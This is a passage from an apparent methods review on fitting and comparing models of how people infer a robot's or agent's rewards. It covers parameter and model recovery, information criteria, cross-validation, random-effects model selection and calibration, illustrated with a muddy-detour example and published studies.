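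Stanley and colleagues tested their Utility Bayesian Model this way before applying it to people. In this model, an observer has a probability distribution over how much another player cares about their own payoff and other people's, and updates it after each of that player's choices. The researchers paired each of 63 simulated observers with each of 15 simulated choosers, making 945 pairs, and ran 24 rounds per pair with random payoffs. The observers differed in how altruistic they initially expected the chooser to be, how sure they were of this, and their temperature, which works like the inverse of λ, so a higher temperature means more randomness. The choosers differed in their actual altruism and temperature.

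These simulations gave two correlations of nearly the same size, but they measure different things. The first measures how well the simulated observers learned. By the last round, their beliefs about altruism had a correlation of 0.886 with the choosers' actual altruism. Observers learned better from more consistent choosers. Over the last three rounds, the correlation was between 0.93 and 0.95 for the least random third of choosers and between 0.80 and 0.84 for the most random third. This shows that an observer who follows the model can learn someone's preferences from 24 choices.

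The second correlation measures parameter recovery, which here means how well the researcher can infer the observer's initial beliefs from only the choices and the observer's predictions. The fitted initial beliefs about altruism had a correlation of 0.891 with the true ones.

Fast learning can make people's priors harder to recover. Observers who start with different beliefs but learn the truth quickly will soon make the same predictions, so later rounds will provide little information about their initial beliefs. A researcher who wants to estimate priors therefore needs predictions from the first few rounds.

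A correlation of 0.891 is high, but about a fifth of the variance in the fitted values is unrelated to the true ones. The test was also fairly easy, because the true values were spread evenly from −1 to 1 and every observer had the same initial belief about self-interest.

Stanley and colleagues later ran a harder check, on models with one to nine parameters. They simulated 73 choosers who each played 60 games. The average correlation between true and fitted parameters fell from 0.97 with one parameter to 0.44 with nine. For the seven-parameter model they went on to use, it was 0.63. The correlations for that model's individual parameters ranged from 0.86 for altruism and 0.83 for self-interest down to 0.39 and 0.37 for two exponents that describe how sensitivity changes with the size of the payoffs.

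These simulated participants made choices, so the check shows only how well one can estimate a person's own preferences from their choices. It did not test estimating an observer's beliefs in a model of this size, which is probably harder because each belief has both a center and a width.

Conclusions about the group can sometimes be sound even when individuals' parameters are recovered poorly. Stanley and colleagues treated the 73 participants' fitted parameters as true, simulated new data from them and refitted the model. The group average of the altruism exponent was recovered with almost no bias, although the correlation between true and recovered values across individuals had been only 0.67 in the earlier check. The averages of the other two exponents were off by about a third of a standard deviation. A researcher might therefore be able to report the average λ in a population even if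 they can't tell which participants have a high λ.

### Two kinds of noise in one parameter

Stanley and colleagues used one fitted parameter, the temperature, for both the randomness that an observer expects from the other player and the inconsistency of the observer's own predictions. Only the expected randomness determines how much the observer should learn from each choice.

Each simulated observer had a single temperature, which set both how noisy their own predictions were and how erratic they thought the player was. The correlation of 0.891 therefore does not measure how accurate the fitted beliefs would be for people whose two kinds of noise differ. If someone predicts carelessly, the fitted temperature may also imply that they think the player is erratic and therefore learn slowly, and the fit may compensate by changing their initial beliefs.

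Two people in the mud example show why the mistakes a person expects from the robot are hard to separate from the randomness in that person's own answers. Ana is a normalized soft observer with λ = 0.5, who thinks that the robot makes mistakes and answers in proportion to her belief. Ben is an exact observer, who thinks that the robot never makes mistakes, but he answers 53 percent of questions at random. After one 3-step detour, both say yes to the 5-step question with probability 0.73, so we could not tell them apart from any number of such answers.

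After five identical detours, Ana says yes with probability 0.99, because even an error-prone robot would be unlikely to take the detour five times if the penalty for mud were small. Ben still says yes with probability 0.73, because he was already certain after the first detour and more examples don't make him answer more carefully. An experimenter can therefore separate inference noise from response noise by asking the same question after different numbers of examples. This works only if the response noise stays constant, but people who get bored by the fifth detour may answer less carefully.

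### Recovering known models

Model recovery extends the procedure to all the candidates:

1. Choose one candidate and draw its parameters from the plausible range.
2. Simulate a complete data set with the real design.
3. Fit every candidate to this data set and record which one wins, using the same criterion as for the real data.
4. Repeat many times, then do the same for each of the other candidates.
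5. Make a table with a row for each model that produced the data and a column for each model that won.

The result is called a confusion matrix. If recovery were perfect, every row would have 100 percent in the column of the model that produced the data and zero elsewhere.

With only the 5-step question, the exact observer with a free lapse rate and the soft observer with a free λ and no lapses can both produce any probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 1. Whenever at least half the people say yes, the two models have exactly the same best score. With the 1-step question as well, there are 441 possible combinations of yes counts, few enough to calculate the table instead of simulating it:

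| Model that produced the answers | Exact observer wins | Soft observer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, 30% lapses | 82% | 18% |
| Soft, λ = 0.5, no lapses | 19% | 81% |

The rows show how often the comparison is right when we know which model produced the answers. With real data we know which model won and want to know which one produced the answers, so we have to read down the columns. Bayes' rule does the conversion:

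P(X produced the data | Y wins) = P(Y wins | X) P(X) / Σ P(Y wins | X′) P(X′)

The sum runs over all candidates X′. If both models are equally probable beforehand and the soft observer wins the comparison, the probability that it produced the answers is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.18), or about 0.82.

The two directions agree here, but they can differ greatly. Wilson and Collins compared five models of people choosing between slot machines. The simplest model, which responds at random, always won on data it had produced. But when it won, the probability that it had produced the data was only 54 percent, because noisy data from the other models also looked random. The most complex model won on only 30 percent of the datasets it had produced, but when it won, the probability that it had produced the data was 97 percent. In this example, a win for the complex model would be much stronger evidence than a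 win for the simple one.

The table also depends on the parameters used in the simulation. When Wilson and Collins made the simulated choices less noisy, the same five models became much easier to tell apart. *The value of confidence* covered a grid of parameter values, with 250 simulated participants for each combination, and read the results in both directions. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* simulated 12 models of belief updating with parameters estimated from its participants, and recovered nearly all of the models. A grid shows which parameter values make recovery fail, and simulating with fitted values shows whether it fails for people like those in the study.

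*How the self-concept structures social role learning* identified every model from data generated by that model, with an exceedance probability of 1. Exceedance probability is the probability that a model is more common in a group than any other model, so this result doesn't mean that one person's answers would be enough to identify that person's model.

### How much the second mud question tells us

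Suppose 19 of the 20 people say yes to the 1-step question. Over both questions, the exact observer scores −16.91 with its best lapse rate of 30 percent, just as it did with the easy question in the previous section. The soft observer with λ = 0.5 and no lapses scores −15.44. Without lapses, the exact observer would give "yes" a probability of 1 on both questions, so any lapse rate lowers both probabilities equally. The soft observer correctly predicts more agreement on the 1-step question.

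The soft observer's lead of 1.47 points is weak evidence for it, since it means the answers are only about 4.3 times as probable under the soft observer as under the exact one. If one person had switched to "yes" on the first question and one to "no" on the second, the exact observer's score would still be −16.91, but the soft observer's would be lower, at −17.02.

The result also assumes that lapses are equally common on both questions, but people may find a 5-step detour harder to judge than a 1-step one. If the exact observer can have a different lapse rate on each question, its best values are 50 and 10 percent and its score rises to −15.22. The soft observer also reaches −15.22 if we fit λ instead of fixing it at 0.5. The exact observer needs one more parameter to reach that score, but these 40 answers don't show that its explanation is wrong.

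Researchers call it mimicry when one model fits data generated by another model as well, or nearly as well, as the model that generated the data. Mimicry differs from general flexibility, because a model that fits many patterns can still be easy to distinguish from a particular alternative if the two rarely fit the same pattern.

Wagenmakers, Ratcliff and colleagues introduced a method for measuring mimicry in *Assessing model mimicry using the parametric bootstrap* (2004). The researcher simulates data from each of two models, fits both models to every data set, and records the difference in their scores. The researcher then compares the difference in the real data with the two resulting distributions, one for each true model. This method uses more information than a confusion matrix, which only counts how often each model wins. Schultheis and Naidu consider it a promising way to account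 for model complexity, and worked to make it more widely applicable in *Multi-Model Comparison Using the Cross-Fitting Method* (2014).

With fitted parameters, the soft observer leads by 1.69 points on the two mud questions. A lead at least this large would occur in about 5 percent of experiments if the observers were exact and lapsed 30 percent of the time, and in about 55 percent if they were soft with λ = 0.5. This favors the soft observer, but again only if the lapse rate is the same for both questions.

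When there are many candidate models, it also helps to know how much a wrong winner's predictions differ from the true model's, because picking the wrong model may do little harm if it predicts almost the same choices. Stanley and colleagues had 526 versions of the formula that turns payoffs into preferences. They simulated 73 participants, mostly using the version that had ranked first on the human data, and fitted all 526 versions to the simulated data. They also calculated how much each version's choice probabilities differed from the true version's, averaged over all 625 possible games and many parameter values.

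The true version won consistently once each simulated participant had played enough games. The threshold is given as more than 76 games in the paper's text and 16 in a figure caption, but the real experiment had about 120 per participant, which is above both. This is reassuring, but it covers only one row of the table. Interpreting a win also requires the rest of the winner's column, which would show how often that version wins when each of the others produced the data. The fitting also left out belief updating to save computation, so the simulation tests the formula for preferences and cannot show whether a Bayesian observer could be distinguished from one who learns differently.

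Wilson and Collins describe successful recovery as the best case, because people's true process is likely to be more complex than any of the candidate models. If people imitate the robot and imitation isn't among the candidates, one of the reward-based observers will still fit best.

### What to do when recovery fails

The researcher should first look for a programming error, which Wilson and Collins have found to be fairly likely. The criterion for choosing a model may also be at fault. Some criteria penalize each additional parameter more heavily than others, and a heavy penalty can make a simple model win on data generated by a complex one. The researcher can repeat the recovery with another criterion, but should settle on one before looking at the real answers.

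If the models make the same predictions, adding participants won't help distinguish them, but changing the experiment might. In the mud example, asking the 5-step question again after five identical detours would be more useful than asking 100 more people the original two questions. With λ = 0.5, the soft observer's probability of answering yes would then be 0.96, while the exact observer's would stay at 0.75, even with a separate lapse rate for each question, because the question is the same.

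If the researcher cannot change the questions, they can fix a parameter, such as the lapse rate, or merge two parameters into one. Fixing a parameter at the wrong value biases the other estimates. For example, if the true lapse rate is 10 percent and the researcher fixes it at zero, the estimate of λ from the 15 yeses is 0.65 instead of 0.76. Merging works well when only the combined effect matters, as with a single temperature in a model that only has to predict answers.

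Recovery analysis is less useful once researchers have collected the data. *Transsaccadic working memory in healthy ageing and neurodegenerative disease* compares it to a power calculation, which researchers normally do before an experiment. The paper also argues that a model comparison has not necessarily failed when it selects a model other than the one that generated the data. If a simple model and a complicated one can produce the same data, a good comparison will select the simple one even if the complicated one generated them, because the simple one is the best explanation of those data.

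That rule is reasonable for summarizing the answers, but choosing examples requires predictions about examples people haven't seen yet. A model of an exact observer who often lapses and a model of a soft observer who never lapses can fit the same 40 answers and still give different predictions about whether showing the detour again would teach people anything. If the researcher can't tell from the data which model is better, they should report both with their fitted parameters and name the examples and questions on which the predictions differ.

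## Comparing the fitted models on data they have not seen

On the 40 answers to the two mud questions, the exact observer matched the soft observer's score only when it had a separate lapse rate for each question.

Adding a parameter cannot lower a model's best fitted score, because fitting can set the parameter to a value at which it has no effect, in this case by making the two lapse rates equal. But part of any improvement comes from fitting chance patterns in these particular answers, which won't recur in new ones. In large samples, a parameter that has no real effect raises the fitted log-likelihood by about half a point on average, and lowers the expected score on new answers by about the same amount. If researchers picked the model with the best fitted score, they would tend to pick the most flexible one.

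### Penalties for parameters

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) corrects for this with a fixed penalty per parameter:

AIC = 2k − 2LL

Here k is the number of fitted parameters, and lower values are better. Dividing by −2 gives LL − k, which estimates the fitted model's log-likelihood on an equally large set of new answers to the same questions.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) has a penalty that grows with the number of answers n:

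BIC = k ln n − 2LL

Dividing the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) by −2 gives an approximation to the logarithm of the model evidence, which is the probability of the answers averaged over all the parameter values that seemed plausible before the data were seen. A flexible model has low evidence if most of those values predicted other answers. If the candidate models were equally probable at the start, the one with the highest evidence is the most likely to have produced the data.

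| Model | k | LL | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, λ = 0.5, no lapses | 0 | −15.44 | 30.9 | 30.9 |
| Soft, fitted λ, no lapses | 1 | −15.22 | 32.4 | 34.1 |
| Exact, one lapse rate | 1 | −16.91 | 35.8 | 37.5 |
| Exact, a lapse rate per question | 2 | −15.22 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

Both criteria favor the soft observer, but only one favors giving the exact observer a second lapse rate. The first row counts as having no parameters only if the researcher chose λ = 0.5 before seeing the answers. The table uses n = 40, but the correct value is unclear because the same 20 people answered both questions, and each person's two answers may not be independent.

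Such disagreements also occur with real data. Garrido-Pérez, Lemoine and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task*, compared several versions of a model of how 23 people learned which choices pay off. BIC favored two simplified versions, with estimated shares of 44 and 35 percent of the participants, while AIC favored the full version, with 70 percent. The researchers chose the full version because in their recovery analysis it had often been mistaken for one of the simplified ones, and they repeated the later analyses with the simplified versions. This was reasonable, but readers should know that which version came first depended on the criterion.

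Cross-validation measures prediction directly. The researcher divides the answers into groups, fits the model to all groups but one, scores it on the group left out, and repeats this for every group:

CV = Σ_g Σ_{i in g} ln P(yᵢ | ω₋g)

ω₋g stands for the parameters, such as λ and the lapse rate, fitted without group g. If we leave out one answer at a time, the exact observer with one lapse rate scores −18.00. This is close to LL − k, which is −17.91.

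When the exact observer has a separate lapse rate for each question, its cross-validated score is minus infinity, because only one person said no to the 1-step question. When that answer is held out, the best-fitting lapse rate for the question is zero, so the model gives the held-out "no" a probability of zero. This problem did not show up in the AIC. A small minimum lapse rate, fixed in advance, would prevent it.

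### What to hold out

AIC and leave-one-answer-out cross-validation both estimate how well a model predicts more answers of the kind it was fitted to. A robot that chooses examples needs predictions about examples that nobody in the experiment saw, so the researcher has to decide which parts of the data to hold out together.

| Held out | What the model was fitted to | What a good score supports |
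|---|---|---|
| Single answers | Other answers by the same people after the same examples | Filling in missing answers |
| Whole participants | Other people's answers after the same examples | Predicting new people |
| Example sets | Answers after other examples | Predicting what people learn from new examples |
| Environments | Examples and questions in other layouts | Predicting what people learn and answer in new layouts |

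Holding out single answers is the weakest test. With enough participants, no observer model could predict held-out answers much better than a table of the share of people who said yes to each question after each set of examples, and such a table doesn't explain anything about learning. Held-out answers may also be too closely related to the answers used for fitting. When a person steers a robot through a grid, the moves before and after a held-out move nearly determine it, so the researcher should hold out whole routes. In a learning curve, it makes more sense to hold out the last answers than random ones in the middle.

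Holding out whole participants tests whether the model describes people in general. A λ fitted to one person's answers can't be used to predict someone else's, so a hierarchical model has to average its predictions over the group distribution of λ. A baseline that only records the share of participants who gave each answer would still do very well on this test, because the held-out participants see the same examples and answer the same questions.

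Testing on held-out example sets can distinguish models that fit all the other data equally well. Suppose 20 new people see five identical detours instead of one and then answer the 5-step question. The soft observer with λ = 0.65, the value that best fits the original answers, gives "yes" a probability of 0.98. The exact observer still gives it 0.75, because repeating the detour doesn't change its inference and we have to reuse the 50 percent lapse rate it needed for that question. If 19 people say yes, the soft observer predicts the answers better, with a log likelihood of −4.33 compared with −6.85 for the exact observer. If only 15 say yes, the exact observer predicts them better, with −11.25 compared with −20.09.

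The researcher can also hold out environments. If a held-out layout appears both as an example and as a test question, the researcher has to remove both from the fitting data, because otherwise the fitted parameters will already reflect how people reacted to that layout. In the most demanding version, all the examples and questions come from layouts the model has never been fitted to.

A model that predicts better in familiar conditions can predict worse in new ones. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, compared economic models of risk preference with machine-learning algorithms that make few assumptions about how people choose. Both predicted certainty equivalents, the sure amount of money that a person considers as good as a given gamble. The algorithms predicted better when the training and test data came from the same domain, such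 as one subject pool or one class of lotteries, but the economic models predicted better when the test data came from a new domain.

This result shows that the ranking of models can reverse when the held-out unit changes. An imitation model with a rich similarity measure might predict held-out answers better than a reward-inference model does, but predict held-out layouts worse. The result concerns gambles, though, so it doesn't show that reward inference would also transfer better than imitation.

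Some models make identical predictions throughout a class of environments, so holding out more environments of that class will never separate them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) discusses two models of how people judge which of two pieces of behavior is better. In one, people consider how far each decision fell short of the best one available, while in the other they consider how much the robot's prospects improved from start to finish. The two models are mathematically equivalent if the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

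The models make different predictions when outcomes depend on chance. In one of the paper's environments, a vehicle that enters a tunnel comes out of another at random, and one exit loses it 50 points. A vehicle that takes the tunnel and avoids the loss has made a poor decision with a good outcome, so the second model predicts that people will prefer it and the first does not. Earlier work had found that these models fitted people's preferences better than the most common model, but it used only environments without chance. Researchers who want an observer model to work for robots with unreliable wheels should therefore include such robots in the held-out environments.

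Chen and colleagues held out one of an experiment's 16 short stories at a time, fitted each model to the other 15, and predicted the belief updates in the held-out story. A story is roughly equivalent to an environment. The same people supplied the answers for fitting and testing, so the models were not tested on new participants, but this matters less when everyone shares one set of parameters.

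In a more demanding test, Chen and colleagues fitted the weights for desire, effort and discomfort to four experiments about sharing food, then used them to predict judgments in two experiments about other situations, such as sharing earbuds or confiding in someone. The correlation between predictions and average judgments was 0.977, compared with 0.988 for weights fitted to those situations. The correlation fell from 0.982 to 0.942 in one of the two experiments but barely changed in the other, from 0.990 to 0.989. The researchers refitted the parameters for how strongly observers update and how noisy their ratings are, so only part of the model was carried over from the food-sharing experiments.

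Even held-out environments may be too easy a test for a model that is supposed to select examples. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a review, explains that the standard confidence intervals for performance in a new domain assume that the old and new domains are exchangeable, meaning roughly that the new one could just as well have been among the old ones. Extensions exist for moderate departures from this assumption, but a robot that searches thousands of environments for the most instructive one departs from it by design. The held-out data should therefore include some examples that the candidate models selected, and these should be scored separately.

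Held-out data also become less useful when researchers repeatedly use them to choose between models. If a researcher tries ten versions of the imitation model and keeps the one that best predicts the held-out environments, its score overstates how well it predicts new environments, even though no parameter was fitted to the held-out ones. The researcher can avoid this by reserving a few environments for a final test after all such decisions are made.

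### When people follow different models

A fixed-effects comparison adds up the log-likelihoods of all participants, which assumes that they all follow the same model. In a random-effects comparison, each person may follow a different model, and the researcher estimates how common each model is. *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* rejects the fixed-effects approach for a study in which people learned from advisers, because the study was about individual differences.

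When scores are summed across people, a few people can decide which model wins. Suppose 20 people each answer enough questions about the robot for us to score them separately. Eighteen favor the soft observer over imitation by 1 point each. The other two plainly copy what the robot did, and favor imitation by 12 points each. Imitation wins the sum by 24 to 18, although nine out of ten people favor the soft observer. *Testing covariance models for MEG source reconstruction of hippocampal activity*, a brain-imaging paper, notes that one model may show large but erratic improvements across a group while another shows modest but consistent ones, and gives this as a reason for using random effects.

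The random-effects calculation starts from the probability of person i's answers when we don't know which model that person follows:

P(yᵢ) = Σ_m r_m exp(L_im)

L_im is the logarithm of the evidence for model m from person i's answers, which researchers often approximate by −BIC/2 or −AIC/2. The share r_m is how common model m is in the population. Multiplying these probabilities over people and applying Bayes' rule to the shares gives several quantities:

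- The expected share of each model, which is also the probability that the model describes a randomly chosen person. Software may report this as an estimated model frequency or an expected posterior probability, though some papers distinguish the two.
- The exceedance probability (XP), which is the probability that a model is more common than every other candidate.
- The Bayesian omnibus risk (BOR), which is the probability that all the models are equally common and the apparent differences are due to chance.
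- The protected exceedance probability (PXP), which corrects the exceedance probability for that risk:

PXP = (1 − BOR) × XP + BOR / M

where M is the number of models. In the constructed case, with every share equally probable beforehand, the soft observer has an expected share of 0.78 and an exceedance probability of 0.98. The omnibus risk is 0.21, which lowers the protected value to 0.88. The expected share is below the 18 out of 20 who lean towards the soft observer because a lead of 1 point is weak evidence about any one of them.

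*VBA* describes a free toolbox for such analyses that also returns the probability that each person follows each model. A researcher could use these probabilities to check whether the two imitators saw different examples from everyone else.

Sohail and colleagues used random-effects model selection to compare models of how 184 people played rock-paper-scissors against three computer opponents of increasing sophistication. In the winning model, players infer how many steps ahead their opponent is thinking and adjust to it. Its protected exceedance probability was 1.00 against five alternatives, including simple reward learning. The same model also had the best raw fit for the language models they tested, but it has five parameters. For GPT-5, one of these language models, a three-parameter alternative fitted equally well before the penalty for extra parameters, and won with a probability of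 1.00 after it.

A protected exceedance probability near 1 means only that a model is probably the most common one. In the study by Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, the full model had a protected exceedance probability of 0.97 under AIC but an estimated frequency of 0.70, so a large minority of people may learn differently. Reports should therefore also give the estimated frequencies.

The summed held-out score is still useful if a robot has to use one model for everybody, because it measures how well that model would predict a new group of similar people. In the constructed case, imitation would do better than the soft observer, because the soft observer predicts the two imitators so badly. But the robot could instead use a mixture of the two models, and one in which 84 percent of people are soft observers and the rest imitate would beat imitation alone by about 12 points.

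### Correlation and likelihood

Many papers measure fit by the correlation between a model's predictions and people's average judgments. The correlation is easy to understand and shows whether a model gets the pattern across conditions right. But it doesn't change if we stretch all the predictions or shift them up or down, so it cannot show whether the predicted probabilities are right.

Suppose 20 people predict whether the robot will go around each of five muddy patches.

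| Extra steps around the patch | People who say "around" | Model's probability of "around" |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 40% | 2% |
| 7 | 45% | 5% |
| 5 | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | 55% | 98% |
| 1 | 60% | 98% |

The correlation is 0.95, but the model is badly calibrated: its probabilities don't match how often people give each answer. It predicts near-certain answers for four of the patches, when people are close to evenly split on all of them. Its log-likelihood is −140.3, worse than the −69.3 from guessing. A robot that relied on this model would conclude that people had already learned the trade-off and stop showing examples.

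Plotting people's answers against the predictions would show the problem. If the model were calibrated, the share of people answering "around" would rise by 10 points for every 10-point rise in the prediction. Here it rises by 1.6. A lapse rate of about 84 percent would fix the calibration, but it would also mean that the model explains almost nothing about how people answer.

Likelihood depends on every individual answer, so a real difference between conditions may hardly affect it if people vary a lot within each condition. Chen and colleagues preregistered the held-out log-likelihood as their main measure and the correlation as the secondary one, but later reversed the order. They reported the change and argued that the likelihood does not capture the differences between conditions that their theory is about.

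The order affects some of their conclusions. Their full model assumes that sharing food or possessions is more uncomfortable in a formal relationship, and a simpler model leaves this discomfort out. The full model did very well by correlation in all six experiments. In two of them, however, it had no detectable advantage over the simpler model in held-out likelihood under the preregistered procedure. The difference was −0.03 points per participant in both, with intervals that included zero. In these two experiments, people were told about the relationship and judged how much the two characters wanted something and what physical obstacles they faced.

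The full model did better in both under the procedure that the researchers finally reported, by 0.34 and 0.15 points. That procedure differed from the preregistered one in two ways. It used the same alternative actions for both models, whereas the preregistered procedure had generated the simpler model's alternatives without mentioning the relationship. It also included the post-hoc extension, in which observers focus more on the alternatives most relevant to the question when an action surprises them. For instance, whether a clean knife was nearby matters mostly for an action the characters did not take.

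Chen and colleagues report that the extension raised the full model's held-out score in three experiments, by 0.44, 0.15 and 0.24 points per participant. It made no clear difference in a fourth and lowered the score by 0.10 in a fifth, and they did not apply it in the sixth. They fitted the extension's strength without the held-out story, so cross-validation protects against overfitting that strength. But they also tried several alternative extensions after seeing the data, and cross-validation doesn't protect against overfitting through that choice. A new experiment with the extension fixed in advance would show whether the improvement is real.

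For selecting examples, I would use the held-out likelihood as the main measure, because the robot needs to estimate how sure people are as well as which example teaches more. I would also report the correlation. If a model has a high correlation but a poor likelihood, the problem may be in how it models response noise rather than how it models learning.

### Guessing, habit and agreement among people

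A log-likelihood of −15.44 is easier to interpret alongside three reference points from the mud data. Random guessing scores −27.73 on the 40 answers. A model of someone who ignores both the examples and the questions, and says yes 85 percent of the time, scores −16.91. A model that predicts exactly the share of yeses each question received scores −15.22, the highest score possible for any model that treats all 20 people alike.

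The exact observer with one lapse rate also scores −16.91. That is almost 11 points better than guessing, but no better than a model in which people habitually say yes, so the score is not evidence about how people infer the reward. Every comparison of observer models should include a baseline like the yes-habit model, in which people's answers don't depend on the examples.

The review of machine learning in economics uses the term completeness for the share of the explainable variation that a model captures. On a similar measure based on log-likelihoods, the soft observer with λ = 0.5 covers 1.47 of the 1.69 points between the habit and the ceiling, or 87 percent. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the two questions leave only those 1.69 points to explain. A ceiling calculated from the same answers is also slightly too high, because it fits the chance variation in them.

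*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* pairs completeness with restrictiveness, which is how much a model rules out. The exact observer with a separate lapse rate for each question reaches the ceiling on completeness. It would have done so for almost any pattern of answers in which at least half the people say yes to each question, so its completeness is not evidence in its favor.

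A baseline with no learning can predict real data almost as well as the best model. In Sohail and colleagues' game of working and shirking, the baseline gave each person a fixed probability of working. The best model of the 67 human players assumed that they consider how their opponent reacts to them. It beat the baseline by 60.0 points in estimated leave-one-out log-likelihood, or about 0.006 points for each of the roughly 10,000 choices. The best model typically gave a probability of about 54.4 percent to the choice a person made, compared with 54.1 percent for the baseline. People may have used the strategy in the model, but most of their individual choices remained unpredictable.

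The usual ceiling for correlations is how well people agree with one another. The researcher splits the participants into two halves at random, averages the judgments in each half, and correlates the averages. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, this ceiling was between 0.996 and 0.997, and their full model's correlations were between 0.987 and 0.991.

These figures apply only to averages over many people. Differences between the experimental conditions and stories accounted for between 24 and 50 percent of the variance in individual ratings, depending on the experiment and the question. The rest came from differences among people, or within the same person, that a model with one set of parameters for everyone cannot explain. A model can thus come close to the ceiling for averages and still predict a single person's rating poorly, which is a problem for a robot that teaches one person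 at a time.

### Simulating answers from the winner

The best of several models may still be a bad one. To find out, the researcher runs a predictive check, simulating complete data sets from the fitted model and comparing them with the real data on patterns that the fitting did not target directly.

Sohail and colleagues drew 2,000 sets of parameters for each winning model, simulated all the participants with each set, and compared the simulated and real data on three statistics: how often players worked, how often they switched between working and shirking, and how much they earned. They accepted a match if more than 97.5 percent of the simulated averages were within 0.05 of the observed average. The model of human players met this criterion on all three statistics. For example, people worked on 33.6 percent of trials, and simulated players worked on 35.2 percent.

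Other best-fitting models did not reproduce the players' behaviour when simulated. When the language model DeepSeek played without a prompt to predict its opponent, simple reward learning fitted its choices best, beating the no-learning baseline by 99.5 points. But DeepSeek worked on about 1 percent of trials, while players simulated from the fitted model worked on 66 percent. This is possible because a learning model normally predicts each choice from the player's real earlier choices. If a player almost always shirks, a model given a long series of those choices will predict the next one well. In a simulation, the model has only its own earlier choices to learn from, and here it gradually drifted towards working.

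The same thing could happen to an observer model fitted to a learning curve. If the model predicts people's next answers from their earlier ones, it may score well even if it can't predict what people would learn from a new series of examples. A robot planning such a series has no earlier answers to use, just as in the simulation.

Which patterns to check depends on what the model will be used for. A researcher who wants to choose examples might compare how fast people's answers change when they see the same detour again, and how well they do on layouts the robot might use for teaching. How consistently people answer a repeated question is also informative. Under the soft observer with λ = 0.65, people answer yes to the 5-step question with probability 0.75. If they answer it twice without remembering their first answer, and draw each answer independently from their belief, their two answers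 will match 62.5 percent of the time. If half of them are instead exact observers and the other half guess, their answers will match 75 percent of the time, but the average share of yeses will be the same, so checking only that share would not reveal the difference.

### How certain the difference is

A lead in the total score needs a standard error. Because all the models predict the same answers, the researcher should calculate the difference between two models for each unit and look at how much those differences vary:

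SE = √(J × variance of d_j)

Here d_j is the difference in score on unit j, and J is the number of units. Comparing the two models' separate standard errors would be misleading, because hard questions lower both models' scores.

For the human players in the working and shirking game, Sohail and colleagues report a standard error of 25.6 for the lead of 60.0 points in log-likelihood. The lead is about 2.3 standard errors from zero, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence, and much weaker than one might expect from a 60-point difference.

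Uncertainty has to be estimated across the units the researcher wants to generalize to, such as new participants or new environments. Suppose the soft observer leads imitation by a total of 12 points over eight held-out environments, ahead by 19 in one and behind by 1 in each of the other seven. If most participants answered alike, resampling them would give a narrow interval around 12. But the standard error across environments is 20, so we can't tell which model would do better in a ninth.

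Chen and colleagues calculated intervals for their likelihood differences by resampling participants. In one of the experiments where the result depended on the procedure, the full model led by 0.34 points per participant (interval 0.23 to 0.47), or about 81 points over 237 people. The interval shows how much the lead might vary if other people read the same 16 stories. An interval for new stories would also require resampling the stories, and could be considerably wider.

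Andrews and colleagues give intervals for the error in a single new domain, which hold for any number of observed domains if all the domains are independent draws from the same source. These intervals are more relevant to a robot, which will show a person a few particular examples and cannot rely on errors averaging out. With only eight environments, however, no method can reveal much about rare failures. For a fixed number of answers, it would usually be better to test many environments with a few people in each than a few environments with many people.

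## What published comparisons have found

Only a few studies have compared rival models of how people interpret behavior by fitting them to people's answers. Most of these studies are about goals, slot machines or payments in games, not robots.

### Inferring goals in a maze

Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of an "alien", drawn as a dot, moving through a maze of 17 by 9 squares towards one of three marked goals. The animation paused before the alien arrived, and people rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes the wall in the middle had a gap, so an alien that walked around the wall was probably not heading for the goal the gap led to.

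Three of the four candidate models are soft observers. They assume that the alien usually takes the most efficient way to its goal. A parameter β, like λ in the earlier sections, sets how reliably it does so. In the first model, the alien has one fixed goal. In the second, it can change its goal along the way, and in the third, it can visit a subgoal first. The fourth candidate is a heuristic that uses only the latest movement and favors the goal the alien has just moved towards.

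In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and rated which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. The table shows how well each model's predictions correlated with the average ratings.

| Model | Current goal | Goal at an earlier point |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 |

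The fixed-goal and subgoal models did badly in the second experiment because each predicts the same answer for every point on a path, while people's answers varied along the path.

The heuristic scored almost as well as the best model (0.96 against 0.97). In the first experiment, all four models made similar predictions on most trials, and the heuristic's largest errors came from a few paths in mazes with a gap in the wall. On these paths, the alien's last few steps fitted two goals equally well, but it had earlier walked around the wall instead of through the gap. People rated the goal that explained this detour nearly twice as likely as the other, while the heuristic's ratings for the two were about equal. These few trials are better evidence that people use the whole path than the small difference in scores is.

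The changing-goal model fit best with β at 2.0 in the first experiment and 0.5 in the second. An action that costs one unit more than the best action is 14 percent as probable as the best at 2.0, and 61 percent as probable at 0.5. Both experiments used the same mazes, but the second experiment's instructions mentioned that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decide where to go. Baker and colleagues suggest that this may have led people to expect more erratic aliens, or that people were less sure of their answers because judging an earlier moment was harder. Since there was no separate response model, β had to account for both effects. A sensitivity fitted in one task may therefore be wrong for another, even in the same environment.

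The experiment couldn't have included an exact observer, because some aliens took paths that were not optimal for any of the three goals. An exact observer would have ruled out all three goals after seeing such a path. This doesn't count against exact observers when a robot always behaves optimally.

### Reward inference against imitation

Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, gave people a choice between copying another player and working out why that player acted as they did. They analyzed data from 43 people who lay in a brain scanner and watched the player choose between slot machines. Three machines dispensed the same three foods in different proportions, and participants never saw which food came out. On a third of the trials, participants chose a machine themselves, knowing that they would be asked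 to eat the food from one of these choices. In separate sessions, they watched one player who ranked the foods as they did and another who ranked them in the opposite order, having learned each player's tastes beforehand.

The study is only indirect evidence about how people infer reward weights. Its participants knew what the player wanted and had to infer what the machines delivered, whereas someone watching a robot usually knows what its actions do and has to infer its reward.

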